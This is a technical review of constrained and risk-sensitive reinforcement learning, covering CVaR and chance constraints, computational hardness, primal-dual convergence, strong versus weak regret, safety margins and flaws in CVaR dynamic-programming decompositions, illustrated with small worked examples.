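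A CVaR limit also requires a choice of ν. Chow and colleagues prove that the original problem is equivalent to choosing the policy and ν together. A policy that meets the CVaR limit also meets the rewritten limit when ν is its value at risk. Conversely, the rewritten expression is never below the CVaR, so a policy meets the CVaR limit if some ν brings the expression down to *d* or less. When costs can add up to only a few different totals, we only need to try those totals up to *d* as values of ν. For the machine with a limit of 1 on the worst-quarter average, these totals are 0 and 1. The linear program gives a reward of 1.0 with ν = 0 and 1.6 with ν = 1.

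Researchers use several versions of this construction. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (2023) stores the remaining budget instead of the accumulated cost and searches over the starting budget. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) applies the idea to rewards learned from people's judgements. *Saute RL* (2022), which handles almost-sure limits, starts the extra variable at the safety limit, so one policy can learn to act under a range of limits.

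The drawback is that recording the accumulated cost increases the number of states. The machine goes from four states to ten, because the accumulated cost has one possible value at the first step and four at the last. The discretized pendulum from Tercan and Ozay's tests needs 17,500 variables per step. Recording an accumulated cost at 1,000 levels would raise this to 17.5 million, and a second cost at the same resolution to 17.5 billion. In the worst case the number of possible totals doubles at every step. If an agent can incur or avoid costs of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, every combination has a different total, and after 30 steps there are more than a billion. McMahan and Zhu found that their exact method took about a minute on a problem with one state, two actions and 15 steps.

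Rounding reduces the number of possible cost totals. Lu and Yi round the starting budget down and each cost up, so any policy that passes the rounded test also meets the true chance constraint. But the test can reject a safe policy whose cost is close to the limit. If the machine's cost is measured in units of 0.3, its limit of 1 rounds down to three units and the cost of a fast step rounds up to four, so the test counts even a single fast step as a violation. With units of 0.25, both are four units, so the test allows one fast step.

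Large problems raise different difficulties. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) notes that the extra variable is continuous and that rewards in the enlarged problem are sparse, which makes it hard for a learner to tell which earlier action caused a result. Chow and colleagues use gradient steps to update the policy, ν and a Lagrange multiplier together, but they prove convergence only to a locally optimal policy. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) shows that another approach, which tries to split CVaR into separate calculations for each state, can misjudge a policy's risk.

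The stricter requirement need not take much more data. Lu and Yi estimate the transition probabilities once and calculate the highest violation probability that is consistent with the samples. They write *q*(*s,b,h*) for the probability of overspending from state *s* with remaining budget *b* at step *h*. If the policy takes action *a* there, at a rounded cost *w*, then

$$q(s,b,h)=\max_{p}\;\sum_{s'}p(s')\,q(s',\,b-w,\,h+1),$$

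where *p* ranges over the plausible next-state distributions. After the last step, *q* is 1 if the budget is negative and 0 otherwise. The same samples can check every policy, so the learner doesn't have to test each candidate separately.

Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the number of samples per state-action pair is

$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}+\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\rho^2}.$$

Here ε is the permitted loss of reward compared with the best policy whose violation probability in the rounded test is at least ρ below the limit. With γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and ρ = 0.01, each term is 100,000. The first term is the same as for ordinary decision problems, and a lower bound shows that both terms are unavoidable. The theorem assumes a simulator that can sample any state and action, a small number of possible next states, and a solver for the resulting planning problem. Lu and Yi do not say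 that such a solver can run in polynomial time.

### Measuring risk per step

Lee and colleagues avoid the enlarged state by applying the risk measure to the cost of a single step instead of the total. Imagine picking one step of the episode at random, with later steps less likely because of discounting. Their constraint limits the CVaR of the cost at that step. For a fixed *t*, this is an ordinary limit on expected cost in which each step costs

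$$t+\frac{1}{\beta}\big(c(s,a)-t\big)_+,$$

where β is the fraction of worst steps. Standard algorithms can then solve the problem in its original state space.

This works because the constraint depends only on how often the policy takes each action in each state, so it is the same for all three machines. A step chosen uniformly at random from the four is fast with probability 1/4 on each machine. The method is better suited to harm within a step, such as when a robot that usually moves slowly sometimes reaches a dangerous speed. It does not limit how much harm accumulates in one episode.

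The duality result has a similar structure. For fixed *t*, the theorem of Paternain and colleagues gives a zero duality gap if some policy is strictly below every limit. Lee and colleagues require such a policy to exist for each *t* in a convex set that contains the best *t* and at least one other point. The best constrained reward then equals the best value of the Lagrangian dual over that set. For a neural network, a gap remains and grows with the network's approximation error, as in Paternain and colleagues' theorem.

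The condition can fail when the limits are tight. The theorem does not cover the machine's static CVaR problem, but that problem has the same form and shows how the condition can fail. With a limit of 1, the best ν is 1, which leaves no room for excess above 1, so no policy is strictly feasible. Raising the limit to 1.5 fixes this, because going fast once then leaves a margin at ν = 1 and nearby values. In practice nobody knows the right set in advance, so Lee and colleagues search over all *t*, which may give only an approximate solution. They leave open whether strong duality holds without the extra condition.

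The algorithm trains a policy for the current *t* and multipliers, then adjusts both by a gradient step and repeats. It returns the policy from a randomly chosen round. With noisy gradients, the proven bound on the number of rounds grows as 1/ε⁸, and each round requires an approximately optimal policy. Even then, the theorem only guarantees a near-stationary point, where small changes to *t* bring almost no improvement.

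In four simulated navigation tasks, the trained policies had zero cost over their last ten evaluation episodes, while PPO without constraints had average costs between 38 and 207. The reward fell from 24.3 to 2.6 in the button-pressing task and from 21.9 to 13.6 in the goal-reaching task, but rose from 0.9 to 2.4 in the object-pushing task. Ten episodes are too few to learn much about rare events, because a policy with nonzero cost in a quarter of episodes would still have about a 6% chance of zero cost in all ten.

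### Why single-episode limits are hard to compute

Maximising reward under a limit that must hold at every moment is NP-complete, by the earlier knapsack argument. Randomising does not help. McMahan and Zhu prove that any randomised policy that respects the limit can be replaced by a deterministic one that also respects it and earns at least as much reward. Under an expected-cost limit, a policy can pack an item with probability 1/2 and count only half its weight towards the limit, so a linear program can solve the problem.

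With two or more limits, finding any policy that meets them is NP-hard. Suppose an agent must load each of a series of parcels onto one of two trucks, and each truck can carry at most half the total weight. A feasible policy exists only if the parcels divide into two equally heavy groups, and deciding whether they do is a well-known NP-complete problem. Accepting a lower reward doesn't help, because finding any feasible policy is already hard.

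When the limit applies to every single episode, a small change in it can also change the best achievable reward abruptly. If the machine must keep its cost to 1 in every episode, it can earn 1.6. At a limit of 0.99, it can't take even one fast step, and its reward drops to 0.8. With a limit on expected cost, the same change would reduce the reward only to 1.592. A Lagrange multiplier cannot measure such a jump, because the reward's rate of change with respect to the limit is not finite there.

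Requiring a deterministic policy makes even the expected-cost problem NP-hard. McMahan motivates the requirement with the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random, which other drivers could not predict. The problem is hard because, when neither the policy nor the environment is random, the expected cost is the actual cost, and the agent again has to pack whole items. With a chance constraint, finding a feasible deterministic policy is NP-hard even if there is only one limit.

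### Polynomial-time approximations

McMahan and Zhu's algorithm and two later ones by McMahan run in polynomial time by relaxing either the limit or the reward.

| Algorithm | Requirements it covers | Reward | Permitted excess over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| McMahan and Zhu | Limits that hold at every step of every episode | At least the optimum | ε |
| McMahan, 2024 | One expected, almost-sure or anytime limit, with a deterministic policy | Within ε of the optimum | None |
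| McMahan, 2025 | A fixed number of expected, chance and almost-sure limits | At least the optimum | ε |

McMahan and Zhu round each cost down to a multiple of ε/*H*, where *H* is the number of steps. This understates the cost of each step by at most ε/*H*, so the total cost of an episode can exceed its limit by at most ε. When they allowed an excess of 10%, their method solved random problems with 100 steps in about two seconds.

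If any excess is unacceptable, McMahan and Zhu run the same algorithm with the limit reduced by ε. The policy then stays within the original limit, but its reward is only guaranteed to match the optimum for the stricter one. On the machine, reducing the limit from 1 to 0.9 cuts the reward from 1.6 to 0.8. McMahan and Zhu found little difference in reward between the two versions in random knapsack problems with up to 50 items, so such large losses may be unusual when costs vary more than they do on the machine.

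McMahan's 2024 algorithm keeps the cost limit exact by reversing the problem and searching for the lowest cost at which a policy can achieve a given reward. The state includes the reward the policy still has to achieve, and at each step the algorithm chooses an action and a new reward target for every possible next state. It rounds these targets, so all the error is in the reward. The method does not cover chance constraints or several limits at once, and its additive guarantee requires rewards that are not too large.

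A polynomial-time algorithm can still be too slow to use. For *S* states, *A* actions, episodes of *H* steps and rewards between 0 and 1, the running time of the 2024 algorithm is proportional to *H*⁷*S*⁵*A*/ε³. Solving the pendulum problem with 2,500 states, 7 torques and 50-step episodes would take on the order of 10³² operations for ε = 0.1.

McMahan's 2025 algorithm divides up the permitted cost instead. At each step, it gives every possible next state its own budget *b*<sub>s′</sub> for future cost. For an expected-cost limit, a choice of action and budgets is allowed if

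$$c(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,b_{s'}\le b,$$

where *b* is the budget at the current state. Choosing the best division is itself a knapsack problem, so the algorithm considers the next states one at a time and rounds the running total. Other requirements replace the sum with a different rule. For an almost-sure limit, every next state that can occur must stay within the budget, however unlikely it is.

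The permitted excess matters most for chance constraints, because it applies to both the cost and the probability. The policy may exceed *d* + ε with probability up to δ + ε. If a designer allows one failure in 1,000 episodes and sets ε to 0.01, the guarantee permits 11 failures in 1,000. A smaller ε reduces this excess but raises the bound on the running time. Because the state must also contain the accumulated cost, the bound grows as 1/ε⁹ for a single chance constraint, so reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 multiplies it by 10¹⁸.

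The 2025 guarantee also requires that costs not be exponentially large and that the number of limits stay fixed as the problem grows. If the number of limits grows as a power of the problem's size, finding a policy that meets every limit to within ε is NP-hard again.

### When a policy can meet a stricter limit

Tetteh and Fleming also tested whether stricter training would bring the worst tenth of episodes within the limit of 25. On navigation tasks with many hazards, they tried four approaches:

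- switching to a safety objective in states from which the agent seemed unable to stay safe
- adding the remaining budget to the state
- adjusting the Lagrange multiplier according to the worst recent episodes
- predicting the distribution of future costs for each action

None of the penalties worked. In the goal-reaching task, reward fell towards zero as the penalties rose, while the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes stayed above about 130.

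The results were different for simulated running robots with a speed limit. In the two tasks where the tail had been worst, several methods brought it within the limit and kept the reward high. One of them was an ordinary Lagrangian method with a lower limit on expected cost, so a designer may not always need a risk measure during training. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the difference depends on whether the policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. The running robots often produced such episodes, but in the navigation tasks safe episodes were either rare or earned little reward.

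The navigation result is hard to reconcile with that of Lee and colleagues, who report zero cost and a reward of 13.6 on the same goal-reaching task. Their figures come from ten episodes, while Tetteh and Fleming tested each policy on 100. Testing Lee and colleagues' policies on more episodes would show whether they had learned to do the task safely or had avoided cost by chance in those ten.

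## Does a guarantee on averaged policies cover the deployed policy?

Many theorems for primal-dual methods bound expected cost averaged over all the policies that a training run produces, but people usually deploy the last policy, which may exceed the limit even when the average doesn't. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, object that such an average hides how far the costs of individual policies swing above and below the limit. A proof that the policies eventually converge doesn't bound these swings in a finite training run.

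Under dual descent, the four-step machine's multiplier cycles forever, so the last policy runs the machine either fast at every step or slow at every step. Saving every policy and deploying the best feasible one doesn't help, because that is the slow policy, which earns half the optimal reward.

### The monitoring problem

The same failure occurs in a more natural task, the monitoring problem of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues. The agent earns its reward at a base but must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions. The best policy chooses between its two available moves with equal probability and earns 1/3 per step, but no choice of fixed bonuses for time in the regions makes it the only optimal policy.

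When the bonuses are Lagrange multipliers λ₁ and λ₂, the Lagrangian also subtracts the constant (λ₁ + λ₂)/3 at every step. The table gives the result for three pairs of multipliers at or near the optimal pair (1, 1).

| λ₁, λ₂ | Policy that maximises the Lagrangian | Time in region 2 | Dual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99, 0.98 | back and forth between the base and region 1 | 0% | 0.338 |
| 1.01, 1.00 | stay in region 1 | 0% | 0.340 |
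| 1.00, 1.00 | any policy | anything from 0% to 100% | 0.333 |

The dual value is within 2% of the optimum in every row and equals it in the last, as zero duality gap requires. However, the policies in the first two rows never visit region 2.

Such a tie is unavoidable whenever the constrained problem can only be solved by randomising. Fixing the multipliers at their optimal values leaves an ordinary decision problem, which always has a deterministic optimal policy. In the monitoring problem, a deterministic policy that depends only on the agent's location always leaves the base for the same region, so it cannot monitor both regions. Some such policy must still score as well as the right one at the optimal multipliers. Ding and colleagues (2023) note that the mistake of fixing the multiplier, even at its optimal value, and then solving an ordinary problem is often called the scalarization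 fallacy.

### Updating the multipliers during deployment

A deterministic agent can do the job if it has a memory. A patrol that goes base, region 1, region 1, base, region 2, region 2 and then starts again spends exactly a third of its time in each place. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues use the multipliers as this memory. They train one policy that takes the multipliers as extra inputs, sampling many values of them, so that it learns the best behaviour for each. In deployment the policy stays fixed but the multipliers keep changing. After every block of *T*₀ steps, of which the agent spent *nᵢ* in region *i*, the update is

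$$\lambda_i\;\leftarrow\;\max\!\Big(0,\;\lambda_i+\frac{\eta}{T_0}\Big(\frac{T_0}{3}-n_i\Big)\Big).$$

As long as a multiplier stays above zero, it is proportional to the agent's shortfall so far in that region, measured in steps. When the shortfall becomes large enough, the policy switches to a behaviour that reduces it.

The theorem guarantees that the long-run share of time in each region meets its requirement with probability 1, and that the expected long-run reward is below the optimum by at most an amount proportional to the step size η. The proof assumes that the trained policy is optimal for every value of the multipliers, that some policy exceeds all the requirements, and that each block gives an unbiased measurement. The last assumption can be relaxed if the blocks are long enough.

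None of this bounds the shortfall early in a run. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues used blocks of ten steps and η = 0.5, so each step short of a region's requirement adds 0.05 to that region's multiplier. The multipliers start at zero, and until one of them exceeds 1, the agent spends half its time at the base and about a quarter in each region. This leaves it short in each region by about one step in twelve. When it first stays in a region, after roughly 240 steps, it is about 20 steps short in both. A deployment that ended there would miss both requirements by a wide margin. Over a longer run the shortfall stays at about that size, so it becomes a negligible share of the total. Reducing η to 0.05 would tighten the bound on lost reward tenfold but increase the initial shortfall to about 200 steps. Starting the multipliers near their optimal values would avoid most of the shortfall, but the designer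 would need to know those values.

In a larger test, the agent had to spend 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. All 100 runs, each 200,000 steps long, met every requirement. The method suits a robot that patrols for months, but it offers little to a patient who receives one course of treatment.

An ordinary primal-dual method could also keep running in deployment, but it reacts more slowly because it has to relearn each behaviour by gradient steps. When Calvo-Fullana and colleagues tried this on the three-place problem, the multiplier for region 1 passed 1 at about episode 382,000, but the policy did not begin to stay in the region until about episode 390,000. This delay made the violation larger.

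### Averaging policies, frequencies or weights

Even if the average over a run meets the limits, a deployed average policy may violate them, depending on what the designer averages. Suppose that in a run on the monitoring problem, the agent spends a third of the rounds alternating between the base and region 1, a third alternating between the base and region 2, a sixth staying in region 1 and a sixth staying in region 2. Averaged over the run, it spends a third of its time in each place. The designer could combine these four policies into one in several ways.

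| Combination | Base | Region 1 | Region 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw one policy at random and keep it | 33.3% on average | 33.3% on average | 33.3% on average |
| Average the action probabilities | 45.5% | 27.3% | 27.3% |
| Average the occupancy measures, then normalise | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

Drawing one of the four policies at random produces a mixture policy with the right averages, but each of the four neglects at least one region completely, so every individual deployment fails. The same problem occurs with the machine that is wrecked in a quarter of its episodes.

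Averaging action probabilities fails because it ignores how often each policy visits each region. Only one of the four policies stays in region 1, and it accounts for a sixth of the rounds, so the averaged policy stays there with probability 1/6, which is too low. Half of all steps in region 1 come from that one policy, so averaging the occupancy measures and then normalising gives the optimal probability of 1/2. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues mention averaging as an alternative to their method and write it as an average of policies. If that means averaging action probabilities, as their formula suggests, the result would fail both requirements in this example.

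A method that solves a linear program already has the occupancy measures and can average them. A neural network does not store its policy's occupancy measure, and averaging the weights of several networks is not the same as averaging their occupancy measures. In Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' four-region test, the policy's average direction of movement is linear in its weights. Averaging the weights of two policies that head for different regions therefore averages their directions, and the agent may reach neither region. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues note that describing the averaged policy by a single set of weights is itself a difficult problem.

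The remaining option is to store every policy and draw one at random. Ten thousand networks with a million weights each need about 40 gigabytes at four bytes per weight. Lu and colleagues object to this memory use. They also object that the guarantee holds only on average over the draw, so the deployed policy may violate the limits badly.

### Weak and strong regret

Averages hide the same problem while the agent is still learning. Regret is the total amount by which a learner does worse than the best feasible policy, added up over *K* episodes. There is one regret for reward and one for constraint violation. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, distinguish a weak version from a strong one. For a cost limit *d*, they are

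$$\text{weak}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(C(\pi_k)-d\big),\qquad \text{strong}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[C(\pi_k)-d\big]_+ .$$

With several limits, the learner's regret is the largest of these sums. In the weak version, an episode well below the limit cancels an episode above it. The strong version prevents this by counting safe episodes as zero.

Over 1,000 episodes of the machine's multiplier cycle, the learner uses 250 policies that always go fast and 750 that always go slow. The weak regret is zero for both reward and cost. The strong regret is 750 for cost, because each fast policy exceeds the limit by 3, and 600 for reward, because each slow policy earns 0.8 less than the optimum. A learner can therefore have zero weak regret even if it exceeds its cost limit in a quarter of episodes indefinitely.

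The formulation affects which kind of regret can be bounded. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* analyses four learners for unknown environments. Two of them solve a linear program before every episode, and two use Lagrange multipliers. All four have regret bounds that grow as √*K*, apart from logarithmic factors, but the bounds are on strong regret for the linear-programming learners and only on weak regret for the Lagrangian ones.

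If the transition probabilities are known, the linear program returns an optimal feasible policy in the first episode, so its strong regret is zero from the start. A Lagrangian learner's policies may oscillate around the limit even with a perfect model. When the probabilities are unknown, each policy from the linear program meets the limits in some plausible model, so it can exceed them in reality only by as much as that model is wrong. These errors shrink as data accumulate, and the proof can add them up without relying on cancellation between episodes. The paper attributes the difference between the two methods to known bounds in convex analysis, not to a weak proof, but leaves open whether a better Lagrangian method could do as well.

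The stronger guarantee takes a lot of computation. For Tercan and Ozay's pendulum with 50-step episodes, the linear program that allows for uncertain transitions has more than 2 billion variables, since it needs one for every combination of step, state, action and next state. The other linear-programming learner makes rarely tried actions look better and safer than the data suggest, so it can use a single estimated model and needs only 875,000 variables. But the part of its regret bound that does not grow with *K* is much larger.

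Müller and colleagues tested whether cancellation happens in practice. They generated random problems with five states, five actions and five steps, and made reward and constraint conflict because a randomly chosen constraint is usually too easy to satisfy. The policies of a standard primal-dual learner kept swinging across the limit, so its strong regret grew in proportion to the number of episodes. Adding terms that damp the oscillation made the policies settle. The standard learner did better on weak regret, so anyone who measured only weak regret would have chosen the less safe algorithm. Changing the standard learner's step size altered how fast it oscillated but not how far. The problems were tiny, and the damped version used hand-picked settings because those from the theorem would have needed many more episodes to show a benefit.

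The damped learner was the first efficient primal-dual method with a proof that strong regret grows more slowly than *K*. The proven rate, *K*<sup>0.93</sup>, is barely slower. At that rate, halving the average violation per episode takes more than 16,000 times as many episodes, compared with four times as many at √*K*. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) lists three other methods with strong regret of order √*K*, one of which requires a safe policy known in advance.

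A bound on strong regret limits how many episodes can have large violations, but not which ones. If the total violation is at most *V*, at most *V*/ε episodes can exceed the limit by ε or more. For example, a learner could exceed its limit by 3 in every episode whose number is a perfect square (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on) and be safe in all others. After a million episodes, its total violation is 3,000, or 0.003 per episode, which is consistent with a √*K* bound. But a million is a perfect square, so the last policy is unsafe. The three √*K* methods in Zuo and colleagues' list have no guarantee that rules this out.

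### Making the last policy converge

A last-iterate guarantee applies to the final policy itself. The usual way to obtain one is regularisation, which adds two terms to the Lagrangian:

$$L_\tau(\pi,\lambda)=R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(C(\pi)-d\big)+\tau\Big(\mathcal H(\pi)+\tfrac12\lambda^2\Big).$$

The entropy 𝓗(π) measures how random the policy's actions are, and τ is a small positive number. The entropy term ensures that each λ has only one best policy, which changes smoothly with λ. The λ² term pulls the multiplier λ slightly towards zero.

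On the machine, the best policy with the entropy term goes fast at each step with probability

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{(\lambda-0.8)/\tau}}.$$

Without entropy, this probability jumps from 1 to 0 as λ passes 0.8. With τ = 0.1, it falls gradually, and at λ = 0.91 it equals 1/4 at every step, which makes the policy optimal. The multiplier now determines the policy, which it could not do before. Each primal-dual update now also shrinks the multiplier and the policy's log-odds slightly towards zero, so the circling described earlier becomes an inward spiral if the step size is small compared with τ.

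The λ² term biases the solution, because the multiplier settles where the excess cost equals τλ rather than zero. With τ = 0.1, the machine's regularised solution has an expected cost of 1.09, 9% above the limit. With τ = 0.01, the cost is 1.008. But a small τ makes the policy very sensitive to λ. If the multiplier is 0.01 lower than the value at which the cost is exactly 1, the cost rises to 1.08 when τ is 0.1 and to 1.90 when τ is 0.01. An accurate answer therefore needs both a small τ and a precise multiplier, which takes many small steps to reach.

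This is one reason last-iterate bounds grow quickly as the permitted error ε shrinks. The table uses figures that Lu and colleagues compiled and proved. It omits constants and logarithmic factors, so the last column is useful only for comparing the methods.

| Method | Policy updates | Conditions | With ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, with an inner loop | 1/ε² | solves a whole learning problem for each multiplier update | 100 |
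| Lu and colleagues, one policy step per update | 1/ε³·⁵ | solves the first learning problem accurately | 3,200 |
| Lu and colleagues, one policy step per update | 1/ε⁵ | any initial policy | 100,000 |
| Ding and colleagues, 2023 | 1/ε⁶ | one cost limit; every state is a possible starting state | 1 million |
| Müller and colleagues | 1/ε¹⁰ | fixed number of steps per episode | 10 billion |

All five assume that some policy stays strictly within every limit. The requirement about starting states is restrictive, because a robot that always leaves from the same dock does not satisfy it. Ding and colleagues' 2023 paper also gives a method whose number of updates grows only logarithmically in 1/ε, but Lu and colleagues point out that its rate depends on constants that may be unbounded.

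The accurate first solution helps because each multiplier update moves the best policy only a little. If the current policy is already very close to the old best policy, one regularised step roughly squares the remaining error, so the policy stays close to the new best policy. From an arbitrary start, one step only reduces the error by a constant factor, so the multiplier has to move more slowly.

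Lu and colleagues' algorithm finishes by fixing the multiplier and running a few more policy steps, then returns the resulting policy. These steps would be pointless without the entropy term, because solving the problem for a fixed multiplier failed on the monitoring problem. The policy converged in the two-action problem where the natural policy gradient primal-dual method had oscillated, and in two grid tasks with 21 and 25 states. For the grid tasks, Lu and colleagues tuned every method by searching for the settings that gave the best feasible final policy.

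The bounds in the table assume exact values for every policy. Lu and colleagues extend theirs to policies that depend on a limited number of features of each state and action, but the features must predict the value of every action to within an error of order ε⁴. For ε = 0.1, that is 0.0001, up to a constant. They leave general function approximation, which includes neural networks, to future work.

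### Safety margins

A last-iterate bound still lets the final policy exceed its limit by ε. Training with a limit of *d* − *m*, where *m* is a safety margin, can remove this excess. On the regularised machine with τ = 0.1, a margin of 0.091 exactly offsets the bias, and the solution is the policy that goes fast with probability 1/4 at every step. Ding and colleagues' 2023 paper uses such a margin to prove that the final policy does not exceed its limit.

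A margin cannot replace the damping. If the machine's limit is lowered from 1 to 0.9, a learner using plain dual descent still alternates between always fast and always slow. It goes fast in 22.5% of episodes instead of 25%, and each of those episodes still has a cost of 4. The weak regret measured against the original limit is now negative, but the strong regret over 1,000 episodes only falls from 750 to 675.

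Zuo and colleagues make the same point about earlier proofs, in which the sum of the margins offsets the sum of the errors. For strong regret, the margin has to be large enough in each individual episode. Their algorithm, FlexDOME, combines regularisation with a margin *m<sub>t</sub>* that shrinks over time, and its excess cost in episode *t* is at most

$$\Big[\,H^{3/2}\sqrt{2\Phi_t}+\frac{4H}{\Xi}\,\tau_t-m_t\,\Big]_+ .$$

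Φ<sub>t</sub> measures the distance between the current policy and multipliers and the solution of the regularised problem, *H* is the number of steps, and Ξ is how far the safest policy stays below the limit. The second term is the bias from regularisation. Zuo and colleagues show that the slowest of these errors shrink as 1/*t*<sup>1/6</sup>, up to logarithmic factors. They make the margin shrink at the same rate but with larger constants and logarithmic factors, so the expression in brackets is never positive from some episode onwards. The total violation then stops growing, except for logarithmic factors in the bound.

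In every episode, the learner loses reward in proportion to the margin. The total shortfall grows as *T*<sup>5/6</sup> over *T* episodes, so halving the average shortfall takes 64 times as many episodes. Zuo and colleagues call this the best balance achievable within their framework. They also prove that, with fixed settings instead of shrinking ones, the policy is within ε of the optimal reward and has exactly zero violation after on the order of 1/ε⁴ updates, ignoring logarithmic factors.

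The theorem's constants are a serious obstacle. The proof allows the largest possible violation in every episode of an initial phase whose length grows at least as *H*⁹. For five-step episodes, *H*⁹ alone is about 2 million. The theorem's margin would start above 40, but the total in a five-step episode cannot exceed 5, so at first no policy could meet the tightened limit. Zuo and colleagues therefore multiplied the margin by 0.00001 in their experiments. On random problems with 20 states, five actions and five steps, FlexDOME then kept its violations close to zero, while a standard primal-dual learner and an earlier regularised one oscillated and accumulated violations. When the limit was fixed, FlexDOME earned slightly less reward than the earlier regularised method. Without regularisation, FlexDOME oscillated too. The experiments support combining regularisation with a small margin, but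 they do not test the margin the theorem requires.

Müller and colleagues suggest a margin for their learner that would make most episodes strictly safe. It shrinks with the number of episodes *K* as *K*<sup>−0.035</sup>, so after a million episodes it is still about 0.6 times its initial size. No margin is possible when the limit is already the lowest cost any policy can achieve, as with a limit of zero on collisions.

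## Do the convex and dual shortcuts survive risk measures and uncertain models?

Duality works for ordinary CMDPs because choosing the policy first and then the worst Lagrange multiplier gives the same value as choosing the multiplier first and then the best policy. A limit on the worst episodes, or on the worst transition model, adds another worst case to the calculation. Several published algorithms choose this worst case before the policy because that splits the problem into small pieces. Swapping the order can't lower the computed reward, but it can raise it above what any policy achieves.

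### Carrying a risk level instead of a running total

Adding the accumulated cost to the state is a valid way to control CVaR, but it can greatly increase the number of states. In a 2015 paper separate from the one on percentile criteria, Chow, Tamar and colleagues proposed a dynamic program that adds a risk level to the state instead. The level lies between 0 and 1, so a modest grid covers it. Many later algorithms adopted the idea, but Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) showed in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that the program can return the wrong policy no matter how fine the grid is.

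These papers work with rewards, so here CVaR is the average over the lowest-reward fraction α of episodes, and higher is better. Suppose an episode starts in state *s* with probability *p<sub>s</sub>*, and a share ζ<sub>s</sub> of the worst episodes starts there. Those episodes make up a fraction αζ<sub>s</sub>/*p<sub>s</sub>* of all episodes from *s*, and this fraction becomes the risk level in *s*. For a fixed policy with total reward *R*,

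$$
\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)=\min_{\zeta}\;\sum_s \zeta_s\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha\zeta_s/p_s}(R\mid s),
$$

where the shares are non-negative and add up to 1, and no risk level exceeds 1. The minimum finds the split that makes the average as low as possible. Applying the same formula at every transition gives the CVaR of a policy over a whole episode.

This formula is exact, and Hau and colleagues give a short new proof of it. The trouble starts when the program also has to find the policy. It picks the best action separately for each state and risk level, which moves the maximum inside the minimum:

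$$
\max_\pi\min_\zeta \sum_s \zeta_s\,\mathrm{CVaR}^{\pi}_{\alpha\zeta_s/p_s}(R\mid s)\;\overset{?}{=}\;\min_\zeta \sum_s \zeta_s\,\max_{\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\mathrm{CVaR}^{\pi}_{\alpha\zeta_s/p_s}(R\mid s).
$$

The original proof assumes that the two sides are equal. Hau and colleagues show that the right side can be strictly larger.

Their first counterexample has one decision. The agent starts in state A or B with equal probability. In B it receives 10. In A it can pass and receive 0, or gamble, which loses 50 with probability 0.4 and wins 100 with probability 0.6. The goal is to maximize the average return over the worst half of episodes. The table gives the value of each action for three ways of dividing the worst half between A and B.

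| Share of the worst half that starts in A | Value if the agent gambles | Value if it passes | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −14 | 6 | 6 |
| 60% | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 100% | 40 | 0 | 40 |

The true CVaR of each action is its lowest value over all splits, which is −14 for gambling and 0 for passing, so the best achievable CVaR is 0. The dynamic program picks the better action for each split first and then takes the lowest result, which is 4. No policy can achieve this because the program's choice depends on the split. Its choice is to gamble if all the worst episodes start in A and to pass if only 40% of them do, but an agent in A doesn't know that share. The agent has to choose one action, and that action determines which episodes are the worst.

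In this example the reported value is wrong, but the program may still choose the right action, because the two actions are tied at the split it settles on. In a second example, with three actions, both the value and the chosen action are wrong. At α = 0.5, one action has a CVaR of 50 and the other two have a CVaR of 0. The program picks one of those two and reports a CVaR of 100. The action worth 50 is the only optimal one at every risk level between 0.375 and 0.6875, yet the program does not select it at any risk level. Hau and colleagues can make the loss arbitrarily large by changing one reward.

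A designer who required a worst-half average of at least 60 would accept this program's policy, whose actual worst-half average is 0. Hau and colleagues list several later algorithms that inherit the error and an application to motion planning for automated vehicles.

### One policy for every risk level

The formula is exact for every fixed policy but can still give the wrong value for the policy that the program returns. This is because the formula requires actions that don't depend on the split ζ, while the returned policy's actions depend on the current risk level, which depends on ζ. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* proves that the program's value for such a policy is never below the policy's true CVaR, and traces any excess to risk levels that cannot all hold at once. In the example, the program assigns state A a level of 0.6. If the policy passes at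 that level, its true worst half consists of every episode that starts in A, which corresponds to a level of 1, but at level 1 the same policy would gamble.

The same paper constructs a decision problem in which no single risk-dependent policy is optimal for every starting risk level. Practitioners had hoped to train one policy on all risk levels and choose the level at deployment, but this can fail to produce optimal behavior. The choice in state A shows why. The agent should pass if the designer cares about the worst half of episodes, but gamble if the designer cares about the plain average, because the gamble is worth 40 on average. The correct risk level in A is 1 in both cases, so a policy that sees only the state and the correct level cannot do both. The paper recommends training a separate policy for each target level.

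### Decompositions that remain valid

The older approach, which adds the accumulated reward or cost to the state, is unaffected. For rewards, its formula for CVaR becomes

$$
\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)=\max_\nu\Big\{\nu-\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb E\big[(\nu-R)_+\big]\Big\}.
$$

The choices of ν and policy are now both maximisations, so their order doesn't matter. In the example, ν = 10 gives −14 for gambling and 0 for passing, and no other ν gives a higher value for either action.

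Value at risk, which corresponds to a chance constraint, does allow a dynamic program with risk levels. Hau and colleagues prove that

$$
\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(R)=\max_\zeta\;\min_s\;\mathrm{VaR}_{\alpha\zeta_s/p_s}(R\mid s).
$$

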